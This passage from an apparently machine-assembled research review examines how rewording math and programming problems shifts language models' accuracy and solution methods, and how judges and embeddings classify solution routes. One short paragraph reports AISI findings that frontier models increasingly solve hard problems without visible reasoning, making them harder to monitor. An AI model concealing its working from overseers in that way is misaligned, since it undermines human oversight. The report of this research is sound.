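A gain of this kind is an upper bound, because it grows with the number of attempts. Each problem had at least six versions: the original, one decomposition, one or more typed reformulations and three concept reductions. Random guessing on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, but with six guesses per question, at least one is right 82% of the time (1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82). A model's attempts at the same problem are more alike than random guesses, so extra attempts still inflate the gain, but by less.

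The researchers measured some of this inflation with GPT-4o-mini:

| What counts as solving the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt at the original | 43.7% |
| At least one success in three attempts at the original | 50.3% |
| At least one success in six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| A success on the original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| A success on the original or any structured rewrite | 76.0% |

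Six attempts at the unchanged problem add 11.1 points, about a third of the 32.3-point rise from the first row to the last. Ordinary paraphrases add another 5.5 points, and the structured rewrites add 15.7 more. The structured rewrites therefore seem to improve accuracy beyond what extra attempts and free rewording provide. However, the researchers ran these controls on only one model, which was one of the two weakest on the original problems. Allowing more typed reformulations for that model raised the ceiling again, to 80.7%.

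Part of the extra gain may come from the rewrite suggesting a solution method, since a list of subgoals is a partial plan that the model can follow. Zhang and colleagues describe one case in which the method visibly changed. A programming task told GPT-4o-mini to add a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, to a list. The model altered the existing list and failed the test. When the rewritten task asked what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. This is a single example, and the researchers chose it because the answer changed too.

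Decomposition gives a fairer idea of what a single rewrite achieves, because each problem had only one. It raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%. The effects differed widely between types of problem, as the figures for the eight models together show:

| Type of problem | Kind of rewrite | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Decomposition | +8.7 |
| Search | Typed reformulation | −24.6 |
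| Classification | Decomposition | +16.7 |
| Classification | Typed reformulation | −23.6 |
| Explanation | Concept reduction | +33.7 |
| Causality | Concept reduction | +23.2 |
| Planning | Typed reformulation | +33.6 |
| Computation | Concept reduction | +6.8 |
| Computation | Typed reformulation | +6.0 |

Typed reformulation also worked best for optimisation, design and verification. The gains in the table are again partly due to concept reduction having three chances at each problem. The losses are more trustworthy, because typed reformulation lowered accuracy on search and classification by about 24 points even though the researchers counted its best version for each problem. Gains were small for computation, the type closest to ordinary mathematics.

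The researchers also tried to choose the right rewrite in advance. They made a rule from the patterns in the first set of problems and applied it to 1,064 new ones. The rule rewrote 19% of the new problems and raised accuracy on those by 11.0 points. Over the whole set, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.8%, and on mathematics it rose by 0.5 points. When a language model chose the rewrites without knowing the patterns, accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by 5.6 points. The rule's average gain was about 2 points, compared with the oracle's 27.6.

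Voting is another way to use rewordings without an answer key. In *RM-PoT*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had the open model GLM-4-9B attempt each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. When they spread the attempts over four rewordings instead of one, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.4% on GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and from 66.0% to 69.1% on a set of algebra questions. On one algebra question, the model succeeded in 7 of 16 attempts with the original wording and 13 of 16 after rewording. They chose that question as an illustration, so it probably exaggerates the usual effect, but wording can evidently have a large effect on a single problem even when its average effect is small.

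Weaker models seem to gain most from seeing a problem restated. Han, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing*, showed models the original problem together with five paraphrases. On 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.8%, while GPT-4o's fell from 67.1% to 66.4% and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 77.2% to 76.9%. They had selected the five types of paraphrase that worked best for a small Llama model on the same problems, so part of Llama's gain may come from that selection.

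### Harder sentences

A problem can keep the same terms and still become harder to read. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, gave five small open models four sets of school word problems and scored each problem for grammatical complexity. The scoring is based on Dependency Locality Theory, which holds that people find a sentence harder to read when related words are far apart. Each score is the sum of three numbers: the content words, the content words that separate each word from the word it depends on, and the grammatical expectations not yet met, such as a verb expected after a subject. "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday" has five content words, and one of them, "12", separates "horses" from "brushes".

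On GSM8K, the problems that each model got right scored about 23 on average, and those it got wrong averaged 2.8 to 5.2 points higher. On MultiArith, a set of short and uniform problems, three of the five models showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, with higher average scores on the problems they got right.

The GSM8K result is hard to interpret because the score is largely a word count. The researchers adjust two of the costs for the size of the problem but add the number of content words unadjusted. Longer problems tend to need more steps, so the models may have failed on them because the mathematics was harder, regardless of the grammar.

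A second experiment changed the sentences directly. For each failed problem, the researchers found a solved problem with similar grammar and asked a language model to rewrite the failed one to match. On GSM8K, each model then solved between 13% and 32% of the problems it had failed, and Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 59.7%. But the best-of-many problem applies here too, because the models got a second try only at the problems they had failed. Accuracy could not go down, although rewriting the solved problems might have produced new failures.

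Williamson and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar sentences lead models to apply a familiar strategy in the wrong place. This is a claim about solution methods, but they acknowledge that they evaluated only final answers. One of their examples makes the claim look doubtful, at least as a general explanation. Mistral failed a long story about a birthday trip to the circus, in which Rachel's parents buy 7 tickets at $44 each, but solved a short version. Both versions call for 7 × 44, and there is hardly another sensible way to solve either. The model may have used the wrong operation, misread the story or miscalculated, and telling which would require seeing its working.

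### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a test of models that edit three-dimensional designs, lists four newer Gemini Flash models released between May and September 2026, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in late September, so Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old. GPT-4o-mini, the only model with matched controls for the best-of-many effect, dates from 2024.

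Ordinary paraphrasing still slightly lowers the accuracy of more recent models. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 4 points on each of two sets of mathematics problems. *Magenta* (2026) reports that the large model K2-Horizon-375B solved 90.0% of the problems in the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, and 86.7% of their paraphrases, a difference of one problem out of 30. The 7-billion-parameter version solved three fewer problems when they were paraphrased.

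Models answer less consistently when a restatement changes the logical form of a statement than when it only changes the wording. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of basic logic questions correctly, but stayed consistent across all the restatements of a question only 86.6% of the time. Switching to the passive voice was the easiest change for most models. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was equally accurate on the basic questions, but its consistency was 60.3%, which rose to 85.4% when it reasoned at length before answering. These are logic questions, so the figures may not apply to mathematics.

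Models also differ in which restatements lower their accuracy. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on restated theorems. GPT-4o never failed on one family of restatements that Claude had trouble with. On another family, which replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% of the time and Claude 6% to 8%. In *RePro* (2026), the accuracy of the very small Qwen2-1.5B fell by 21.1 points on the easiest level of a competition dataset after the problems were rewritten, while some other models improved, often because the rewrites had made the conditions clearer. In both papers, the effect of wording on accuracy seems to depend on the model, but neither result shows whether the models used different methods.

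Some early reports of large drops in accuracy have not held up well. An influential 2025 paper, *GSM-Symbolic*, changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and, in some versions, added irrelevant details. It presented the resulting drops as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the work on 20 open models and argues that the statistics behind this claim were weak. For Gemma 7B, the original paper reported a fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, while the repetition found a fall from 48.0% to 47.7%. The repetition still found a larger drop for Llama 3 8B, from 55.0% to 47.4%.

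*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun with Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models, at first reproduced the original fall in accuracy when details meant to be irrelevant were added to problems. The fall shrank drastically after the author removed problems in which the added detail could reasonably affect the answer. On the removed problems, the models had arguably solved a different problem correctly.

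### Why accuracy reveals little about routes

A model's accuracy on a given wording depends on how often it takes each route and on how often each route succeeds:

accuracy = Σ (share of runs that use the route) × (success rate of the route)

The sum runs over all the routes the model uses. Even with two routes, the unknowns are the share of one route (which fixes the share of the other) and the two success rates. An accuracy experiment measures only the sum.

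If two solution methods succeed equally often, rewording a problem can change how often a model uses each one without changing its overall accuracy. This becomes more likely as models improve, because a model that can solve nearly every school problem by any method will score about the same whichever method it uses.

Restating a problem can change a model's accuracy without changing its choice of method, if the new wording changes how often each method succeeds. The sign errors in the geometry experiment could be an example, since a model that always uses the vector formula has more chances to make a mistake when the components include minus signs.

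A model's overall accuracy can stay the same even when many of its individual answers change. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding distracting statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Comparing answers problem by problem shows these reversals, but not whether the model used a different method.

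The prompt in the geometry experiment required every model to write out its reasoning next to its answer, and half of the algebra experiment consists of programs. Anyone who has those outputs could sort them by solution method, then estimate separately how often the models use each method and how often each method gives the right answer.

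## How to tell which route a solution takes

Sorting solutions by route requires separating differences in method from differences in write-up. Lee and colleagues developed a procedure for this and checked it against human judgements.

### From a solution to a label

The procedure first discards problems that offer little choice of route. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, a small model tried each one, and GPT-5.2 then judged whether the successful approaches really differed. Lee and colleagues kept problems with at least three different successful approaches. About a third of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, passed this test, but only 9 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems did. School word problems like those in GSM8K, which many accuracy experiments use, therefore probably leave little room for wording to change the route.

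Next, a language model sorts the correct solutions to a problem into groups, using the researchers' three criteria of tools, set-up and viewpoint. For example, two solutions differ in set-up if one defines an auxiliary function and the other substitutes directly.

The judge groups at most eight solutions at a time by method and writes a sentence or two on why each group's method works. It then compares one solution from each group to merge matching groups from different batches. In early trials, the judge separated solutions because they used different notation, different checking steps or equivalent formulas. The final instructions are to merge doubtful cases, and usually to merge two solutions if the same sentence explains why both work.

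One problem is to find the length of CD in a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, where CD bisects the angle at C and meets AB at D. Lee and colleagues print six correct solutions by one model. All six use the angle bisector theorem to find that AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then put the side lengths into a ready-made formula, CD² = AC × BC × (1 − AB²/(AC + BC)²) = 180 × 8/9 = 160. Another uses Stewart's theorem, which relates the sides of a triangle to a line from a corner to the opposite side. The last finds the cosine of angle A and applies the law of cosines to triangle ACD. They all get √160, or 4√10.

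The four solutions that use the formula don't need the 5 and the 4 they have just calculated. Much of the text is the same in all six solutions, and the methods differ only in the step that produces the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its labels on this step, which it calls the decisive move. It also defines the routes separately for each problem, because a label such as "casework" can mean different things in different problems.

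### How far people and judges agree

To see whether people recognise the same distinctions, Lee and colleagues gave 17 annotators 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Each pair went to two annotators, who independently judged whether both solutions used the same approach. They agreed on 64 pairs (80%). The researchers had picked 40 pairs that they thought used the same approach and 40 that they thought did not, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

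Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. The 67% figure is rough because, judging from the percentages, only 36 pairs came from those two subjects. The low agreement is still worrying for research on framing, since in these subjects the same problem can easily take a geometric, algebraic or probabilistic form.

The researchers settled the disputed pairs themselves and compared the judge's labels with the final set. The judge, GPT-5.2, matched 68 of the 80 labels (85%). Only 2 of its 12 errors were on the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed, so the other 10 must have been on the 16 disputed pairs, where it did slightly worse than guessing. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 85%, but it made 7 errors on the clear pairs, which leaves 5 on the disputed ones. Both judges handle clear cases fairly well, but the label on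 a borderline pair depends heavily on who or what assigns it.

Yang and colleagues report similar figures for a harder task, in which the labeller must choose among several routes. People agreed 93% of the time when they grouped human-written solutions to 30 competition problems. Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, gave the same route label to 85% of 924 model-written solutions. People who checked a sample of the solutions on which the AI coders agreed matched the shared label only 85% of the time. Keeping only the labels on which two AI coders agree therefore still leaves many that a person would reject.

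The same judge can also give different answers on different runs. In *PriorProof* (2026), which compares the novelty of techniques in formal proofs, the best model judge changed its decision in 17 of 100 cases when the researchers repeated the run with identical settings.

### Why word overlap and embeddings fail

A program that measures how much two texts differ would be cheaper and more consistent than a judge. One common measure, bigram distance, uses pairs of adjacent words:

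distance = 1 − (word pairs found in both solutions) / (word pairs found in either)

Another approach uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists depends on the angle between them.

Both distances can miss a real difference in method when solutions share much of their text. Correct solutions to a problem repeat its conditions, its obvious first steps and the format of the answer. All six triangle solutions, for example, contain nearly the same calculation of AD and DB. Lee and colleagues calculated how common each word of a solution was among all the correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 61% for the median problem, and both distances were much worse at recognising different approaches on problems above that level.

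Rewording causes the opposite mistake, making solutions that use the same approach look different. When the researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, even small changes in wording or notation left same-approach pairs further apart than the original pairs with different approaches. Changing the whole layout as well made little further difference. A more elaborate measure, in which a language model summarises the steps before they are embedded, did no better than counting word pairs.

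Embeddings also follow wording when the texts are problems instead of solutions. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searched 117,088 competition problems for the originals of 500 reworded ones. With the heaviest rewording, neither of the two embedding models ever ranked the original first. They deliberately made the test hard by including decoys that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. One decoy that differed from the search text only in a reversed inequality sign scored 0.86 for similarity, while the true match scored 0.82.

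### Labelling what each step does

Some researchers label the steps of a reasoning trace by their purpose. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) adapted categories that Alan Schoenfeld had derived from recordings of people thinking aloud. They used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences from 15 models' solutions to 100 problems. The labels were Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Verify, Monitor (remarks about progress or confusion) and Answer. GPT-5's labels matched human labels for 86% of a set of 7,067 sentences.

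These labels do not identify the route, because a solver could read the triangle problem, plan, calculate and answer in the same order whether it used Stewart's theorem or the law of cosines. The labels are more useful for finding where a model tries a method and abandons it. In the traces of the seven open reasoning models, between 9% and 14% of the text was exploration, so many traces may not follow a single route from start to finish. An experimenter needs a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to label the route that leads to the final answer and record the abandoned ones separately.

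A trace may also omit the computation that produced the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in AISI's tests, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for problems solved by earlier models.

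### When only the vocabulary changes

In experiments on framing, a judge may mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in route. A solution to a geometrically worded problem usually repeats the geometric words, and the judge may take them as a sign of a geometric method. Lee and colleagues did not face this difficulty because the two solutions in each of their pairs answered the same problem statement.

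Suppose a model solves the committee version of the 32 problem by choosing the chair first, which gives 4 × 2³. Given the cube version, it chooses one of four directions for an edge and sets each of the other three coordinates to 0 or 1, which again gives 4 × 2³. The direction corresponds to the chair and the other coordinates to the other three people, so the two solutions use the same argument even though one is about people and the other is about edges.

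The judge's instructions can make this mistake more likely. *Distributional Clarity* (2026) also uses a model to compare methods, and its instructions give a geometric approach and an algebraic one as an example of different methods. That example is sensible when both solutions answer the same problem statement, but when the statements differ, the judge could easily mistake words borrowed from the problem statement for a method.

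The viewpoint criterion causes trouble even for a careful judge. If a different viewpoint counts as a different approach, a solution about edges arguably differs by definition from one about committees. Any model that uses the problem's own terms will then seem to change its route whenever those terms change. For experiments on wording, it would be better to count a change of viewpoint only if it changes a step of the argument.

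Shared vocabulary can also hide a change of route. One solver counts the four-dimensional cube's edges by direction, while another counts four edges at each of the 16 corners and halves the total. Both solutions use many of the same geometric words.

How much damage this does depends on whether the judge makes the same errors under every wording. Let p be the true share of solutions that take a route, s the chance that the judge recognises that route, and f the chance that it wrongly gives the same label to a solution that takes another route. Then:

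labelled share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If s and f are the same for both wordings, the judge's errors only shrink a real difference, by the factor s − f. If s or f changes with the wording, the errors can also create a false difference. Suppose 30% of solutions are geometric under both wordings and the judge recognises 90% of them. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other solutions as geometric when the problem is in algebraic terms, and 25% when it is in geometric terms. The labelled share is then 0.27 + 0.035 = 30.5% for the algebraic wording and 0.27 + 0.175 = 44.5% for the geometric one, a false shift of 14 percentage points. If every model repeats the words of the problem statement, this shift will appear in all of them and look like a wording effect.

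Those error rates are invented, and it is unclear how large the real ones are. There is reason to think judges respond to surface features, though. In their search for reworded problems, Rashid and Kellis also had language models pick the best of the ten closest matches. The models recovered a net 5% to 63% of the originals that the embeddings had ranked in the top ten but not first. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) notes that people record a tie between nearly identical solutions, while a model judge may respond to a small surface difference. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to vary its approaches as measured by one judge, the variety measured by a second judge fell.

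### Guarding against the vocabulary

Hiding the problem statement from the judge is not enough to stop it from inferring the method from the problem's wording, because the solution usually repeats many of the same words.

A stronger precaution is to restate every solution in common notation before the judge sees it. For the 32 problem, the strings of 0s and 1s that describe the cube's corners can also describe sets of people. The committee solution and the count by direction then both become the same procedure, "choose one position, then fill in the other three". The count by corners is still different, because it becomes "choose a string, choose a position to change, then halve".

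*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a related technique for creating variants of a problem. The technique reduces the original solution to a list of steps without their specific content, and five model judges check that the variant's solution follows the same steps. A language model that restates solutions may tidy them up or substitute a more familiar method, so people should compare a sample of the restatements with the original solutions.

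The judge can also compare the equations or lemmas that each argument depends on. In *ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks each proof into claims and steps without seeing the other proof, then looks for matches. To match two pieces, the model must name something specific they share, such as a technique or an intermediate claim.

In one example, Claude Opus 5 proved that there are infinitely many primes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out the same argument in its own way. The system matched the lemmas, the theorems and their proofs. For two proofs of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that used different methods, it found strong matches only between the definitions and between the theorem statements. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tried only four pairs of proofs and assessed the matches themselves.

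Formal proofs, which a computer can check, make the comparison easier to automate. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) tested 18 measures on 19 proofs of three theorems. The most successful measures compared all the results each proof depends on, directly or indirectly, and ordered the proofs as Nikolaou expected for all three theorems. Under these measures, however, a proof that cites a result looks different from one that works through the same argument. The triangle problem could cause a similar error, because a solution can quote the ready-made formula for CD without mentioning Stewart's theorem, from which the formula follows.

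Even with precautions, an experimenter needs to test the judge on solutions whose routes are already known. People can write the same solution in geometric, algebraic, probabilistic and everyday terms, and the experimenter can count how often the judge calls two versions different. The test should also include different routes written in the same vocabulary, because otherwise a judge that called every pair the same would get a perfect score. The results give estimates of s and f for each wording. If these estimates differ enough between wordings to produce the shift seen in the experiment, the experiment has not shown a change of route.

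### How finely to divide the routes

Even a judge that makes no mistakes needs a rule for how different two solutions must be to count as separate routes. For example, one route to 32 chooses the chair first, and another replaces k·C(4,k) with 4·C(3,k−1) in the sum. Fine categories would separate them, because the first is a counting argument and the second manipulates a formula. Both take out a factor of 4 and count the subsets of a three-element set, so coarser categories would group them together.

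Suppose a model chooses the chair first in 90 of 100 runs on the committee statement and in 20 of 100 runs on the algebraic sum, and uses the formula in the rest. Fine categories would show a shift of 70 percentage points, but coarse categories would show none because they put all 200 solutions in the same group.

The better choice depends on the experiment's purpose. If the aim is to learn whether several evaluators are likely to make the same mistake, the categories should separate methods that fail at different points. The fine categories are better for that here, because a solver who chooses the chair first has no factorials to cancel and so can't make an error in that step.

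Researchers differ on when two solutions count as different routes. One problem in Yang and colleagues' collection asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One route is to arrange all nine cubes and remove the last, which gives 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. The other is to treat each colour of leftover cube as a separate case and add 280 + 420 + 560. GPT-5.4 instead started with all 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those with too many of some colour. The coders classified this as the second route, but a labeller who sorted solutions by the mathematical tools they use might well have called it a third.

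Other schemes allow two solutions to be partly similar, rather than only the same or different. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) typically gives each solution three to five labels from a list of 30 general strategies, so two solutions can share some labels but not others. The judge in *SnapJudge* (2026) scores the similarity of two proofs from 1 to 10. Both methods keep more detail, but they don't show which kind of similarity matters. Nikolaou compared Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes with Furstenberg's, which uses topology. The proofs depend on very different lemmas, but when he ran both as procedures on a finite list of primes, they produced the same missing prime, the smallest prime factor of the list's product plus one.

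An experimenter who chose the categories of solution method after seeing the results could make a wording effect appear or disappear. It is safer to fix the categories in advance and report results for both a coarse and a fine set.

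## Experiments on language models: the method used when the wording changes

Very few experiments have recorded which method a language model uses when the wording of a problem changes. In mathematics, the closest experiments used only two probability problems, which four chatbots answered, mostly once per version. There is far more data on programming, but the largest experiment there changed only the text around each task's statement.

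### Percentages and counts

The facts in a probability problem can appear as percentages or as counts of people, and psychologists have long known that this choice affects how people solve it. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses cancer screening as its main example. A 40-year-old woman who attends routine screening has a 1% probability of breast cancer. The probability that her mammogram will be positive is 80% if she has breast cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't. The task is to work out how likely she is to have breast cancer, given that her mammogram is positive.

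Bayes' theorem gives the answer by dividing the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

The other version describes 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. That makes 8 + 95 = 103 positive results, and 8/103 is again about 7.8%. Researchers call these counts natural frequencies. The solver needs only an addition and a division, and can ignore the 10 and the 990.

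Dividing all the counts by 1,000 gives the first calculation, so a coarse classification would treat the two as one method. A finer classification would separate them, because solvers can go wrong at different points in each. A solver working in percentages can forget to multiply by the 1%, whereas the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem in two versions, a week apart, and wrote down their reasoning. The researchers counted a solution as Bayesian only if the answer was right and the written work showed a valid way of reaching it. By this standard, 16% of solutions were Bayesian when the problem gave three percentages, as in the screening problem, and 46% were when it gave the matching counts. When a shorter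 version gave only the overall rate of positive results and the rate of having both cancer and a positive result, 28% of solutions were Bayesian with percentages and 50% with counts.

The mistakes changed as well. Some students subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which would give 80% − 9.6% = 70.4% in the screening problem. They did this in 30 of 433 answers to the versions with three percentages and in 4 of 445 answers to the matching versions with counts.

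### Students who turn the counts back

These figures measure how often people found a valid method, but not whether those who were given counts worked with them. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) examined this in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and one in counts. The count version asked for a "proportion", which a student can give as a percentage or as counts, and the percentage version mentioned a sample of people that a student could count.

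Some solutions mixed the two formats, so the researchers classified them by how the student found the total number or probability of positive cases. They classified a solution as using counts if the student added two counts, and as using percentages if the student multiplied probabilities. Two raters agreed on 97% of the solutions they both classified.

Students converted counts to percentages on 49% of the problems that supplied counts, but converted percentages to counts on only 18% of the problems that supplied percentages. The wording mattered, since students used counts 51% of the time when they were given counts, compared with 18% when they were given percentages. But they also favoured percentages overall, which the wording cannot explain.

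Converting the counts seems to have made students less accurate. On one of the two problems, 61% of students who kept the counts they were given were right, compared with 9% of those who converted them. But the students chose their own method, so the better ones may simply have been more likely to keep the counts.

Weber and colleagues attribute the habit to the Einstellung effect, also called a mental set, in which a solver sticks to a familiar method when an easier one is available. In the classic experiment, Abraham Luchins (1942) taught people a complicated way to measure out water with three jars. Most of them kept using it on later problems that had a much simpler solution. German schools teach probability mainly through percentages and fractions, which could have the same effect over several years.

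If a language model converted the counts, as half of these students did, that would be good evidence of a preference that persists despite the wording. A statement in counts favors the shorter calculation, and converting the counts adds work, so the cause would have to lie in the model. Giving other models the same statement would help show whether the preference was particular to that model or a habit they all shared.

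### The same formats given to chatbots

Krohling (2023), in *Bayesian artificial brain with ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT the same problem in percentages and in counts. In a certain village, 10% of people lie, 80% of the liars have red noses, and so do 10% of everyone else. Given the percentages, ChatGPT wrote out Bayes' theorem and calculated the probability that a red-nosed person lies as 0.08/0.17, or 47.06%. Given the counts, it added the 8 red-nosed liars to the 9 other people with red noses and got 8/17.

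Krohling also gave ChatGPT nine more problems, all stated in counts. None of the ten printed answers to problems in counts uses Bayes' theorem, although several restate a count as a percentage. The answer closest to a conversion is about cookies. Of every 100 cookies, 20 are salty. There are 14 round salty cookies and 24 round sweet ones, so 14 of the 38 round cookies are salty. ChatGPT found the total of 38, but then multiplied this by 20%, the share of salty cookies in the whole packet, and answered 8. Krohling describes all the answers as correct, but this one and two others are wrong.

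The sample is tiny, and the question changed along with the numbers. The percentage version of the red-nose problem asked for a probability, while the other version asked how many people would lie. ChatGPT may have been responding to the change in the question rather than to how the facts were presented. The ChatGPT model tested was also from 2023 and did not reason at length before answering.

Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, tested three newer models in February 2025 on a puzzle from a children's colouring book. A girl has left a card in one of three books. The card is in book 3, next to the cat, 90% of the time. The cat denies that the card is there. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when the card is elsewhere.

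In percentages, the probability that the card is next to the cat and the cat denies it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The probability that the card is elsewhere and the cat truthfully denies having it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The card is therefore in book 3 with probability 0.18/0.27, or two thirds. In counts, over 100 rounds the cat makes 18 false denials and 9 true ones, which gives 18/27.

Araya first gave the models the puzzle alone, then added instructions that pushed them more and more firmly towards counting:

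| Added instruction | Gemini Flash 2.0 | ChatGPT o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No valid calculation in either of two runs | Judged a lie unlikely and chose the wrong place | Bayes' theorem, correct |
| Use natural frequencies | Mentioned 100 cases, then argued in percentages | Bayes' theorem, then 180 of 270 cases | Switched back and forth, and wrongly got 50% |
| Count 100 plastic blocks | Counted the 18 and left out the 9 | Mixed both, then 18 of 27 | Bayes' theorem, then 18 of 27 |
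| Colour the blocks too | Counted the 18 and left out the 9 | Counted cases correctly | Bayes' theorem, then 18 of 27 |

The experiment is too limited to support Araya's conclusion that the models have a persistent bias towards symbolic reasoning, which Araya compares to a phobia of natural frequencies. The puzzle was always in percentages and only the instructions changed, so a model that worked in percentages was following the puzzle's wording. No model received the facts as counts, so none had the chance to convert them back into percentages. Each model also tried each version only once, apart from Gemini's second attempt at the plain puzzle, which is too few attempts to calculate how often a model used each method.

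The results are better evidence of which methods the models can carry out than of which they prefer. In the three runs that called for counting, o3-mini completed the count every time, DeepSeek twice and Gemini never. DeepSeek also applied Bayes' theorem in every run that told it to count, which is the best hint of a preference. Repeating the puzzle many times in both formats, with a question that allows either kind of answer, would show whether DeepSeek still uses the theorem when the facts are given as counts.

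### The same arithmetic in an easier story

Older experiments on children's word problems are also relevant to how models plan a solution. In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic. One problem in each pair described a transfer, such as "Alice has 5 apples and gives 3 to Bob. How many does she have?" The other made a comparison, such as "Alice has 5 apples and Bob has 3 fewer. How many does he have?" Both are solved by 5 − 3 = 2, but young children find the transfer easier. They can solve it by counting, whereas the comparison seems to require matching one set of apples against the other.

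Nearly all the models did better on transfers too. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered directly, it got 61.0% of transfers and 33.4% of comparisons right. Step-by-step reasoning raised these scores to 97.0% and 93.0%, narrowing the gap. GPT-4 Turbo, also reasoning step by step, got 99.2% of transfers and 91.4% of comparisons right. Mistral 7B, a small model, did better on comparisons when it wrote out its steps.

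The researchers see this as a child-like bias in solution planning, the stage at which a solver turns the situation into a series of calculations. But they scored only the answers. A model could have chosen the wrong operation or misread who had more apples, and the scores are no evidence that it matched sets as a child does. A simpler explanation is that transfer problems are more common in the training data. In a sample of three public collections of word problems, transfers of the relevant kind outnumbered comparisons by about 14 to 1.

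Carrying a digit from one column to the next makes a sum harder for a child, but it made almost no difference to the models. The researchers suggest that the carrying effect in people comes partly from limits on working memory, which language models may not share. They tested only English and warn that some effects may vary between languages. In German, for example, people say the units before the tens, and the carrying effect is stronger.

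### Algorithm choice in code

Computer programs are easier to sort by method than written solutions, because their structure shows how they work. For example, a program can compute the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, by recalculating all the earlier numbers every time, storing them, or keeping only the last two. It can also compute a distant number quickly by multiplying matrices. All four methods pass the same small tests.

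Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, ran 46,535 trials with 15 model configurations on 11 programming tasks of this kind. They kept each task's statement fixed and added a line of context, such as a priority ("execution speed"), a role ("junior" or "academic") or a team name. A program then classified the algorithm from the structure of the code, and was right on 87% of a validation sample.

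Some of the shifts were large. When the task was to visit every item in a branching data structure, recursive programs, which call themselves again on each branch, made up 89% of the solutions if the added line stressed readability and none if it stressed saving memory. On a task that involved limiting how many requests a user can make, stressing memory cut one method's share from 90.0% to 3.6%. Each share typically combines about 35 runs across the models, so chance cannot explain such differences.

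When a prompt changes the requirements, a change of algorithm is not quite a wording effect. A programmer who hears that memory is short, for example, should choose a different algorithm. Team names, project codes and colour themes are a better test of wording because they have nothing to do with the task. Across the five models with repeated runs, changing one irrelevant label for another shifted the mix of algorithms by 26 percentage points on average. The median shift was zero, so the mix did not change in at least half of the combinations.

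That average probably overstates the effect. Each model saw each label only five times, so a single unusual program changes a share by 20 points, more than the researchers' 15-point threshold for a real shift. They also took the largest difference between any two labels, and models often gave different programs on identical runs even with the randomness setting at zero. A fair baseline would be the largest difference between several batches of runs with the same label.

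The result on the Fibonacci task is harder to attribute to noise. When the prompt had no added line, 35% of programs used the version that keeps only the last two numbers. With an irrelevant label, the share was between 68% and 84%. Every label raised the share, perhaps because the mere presence of extra context favours a conventional solution.

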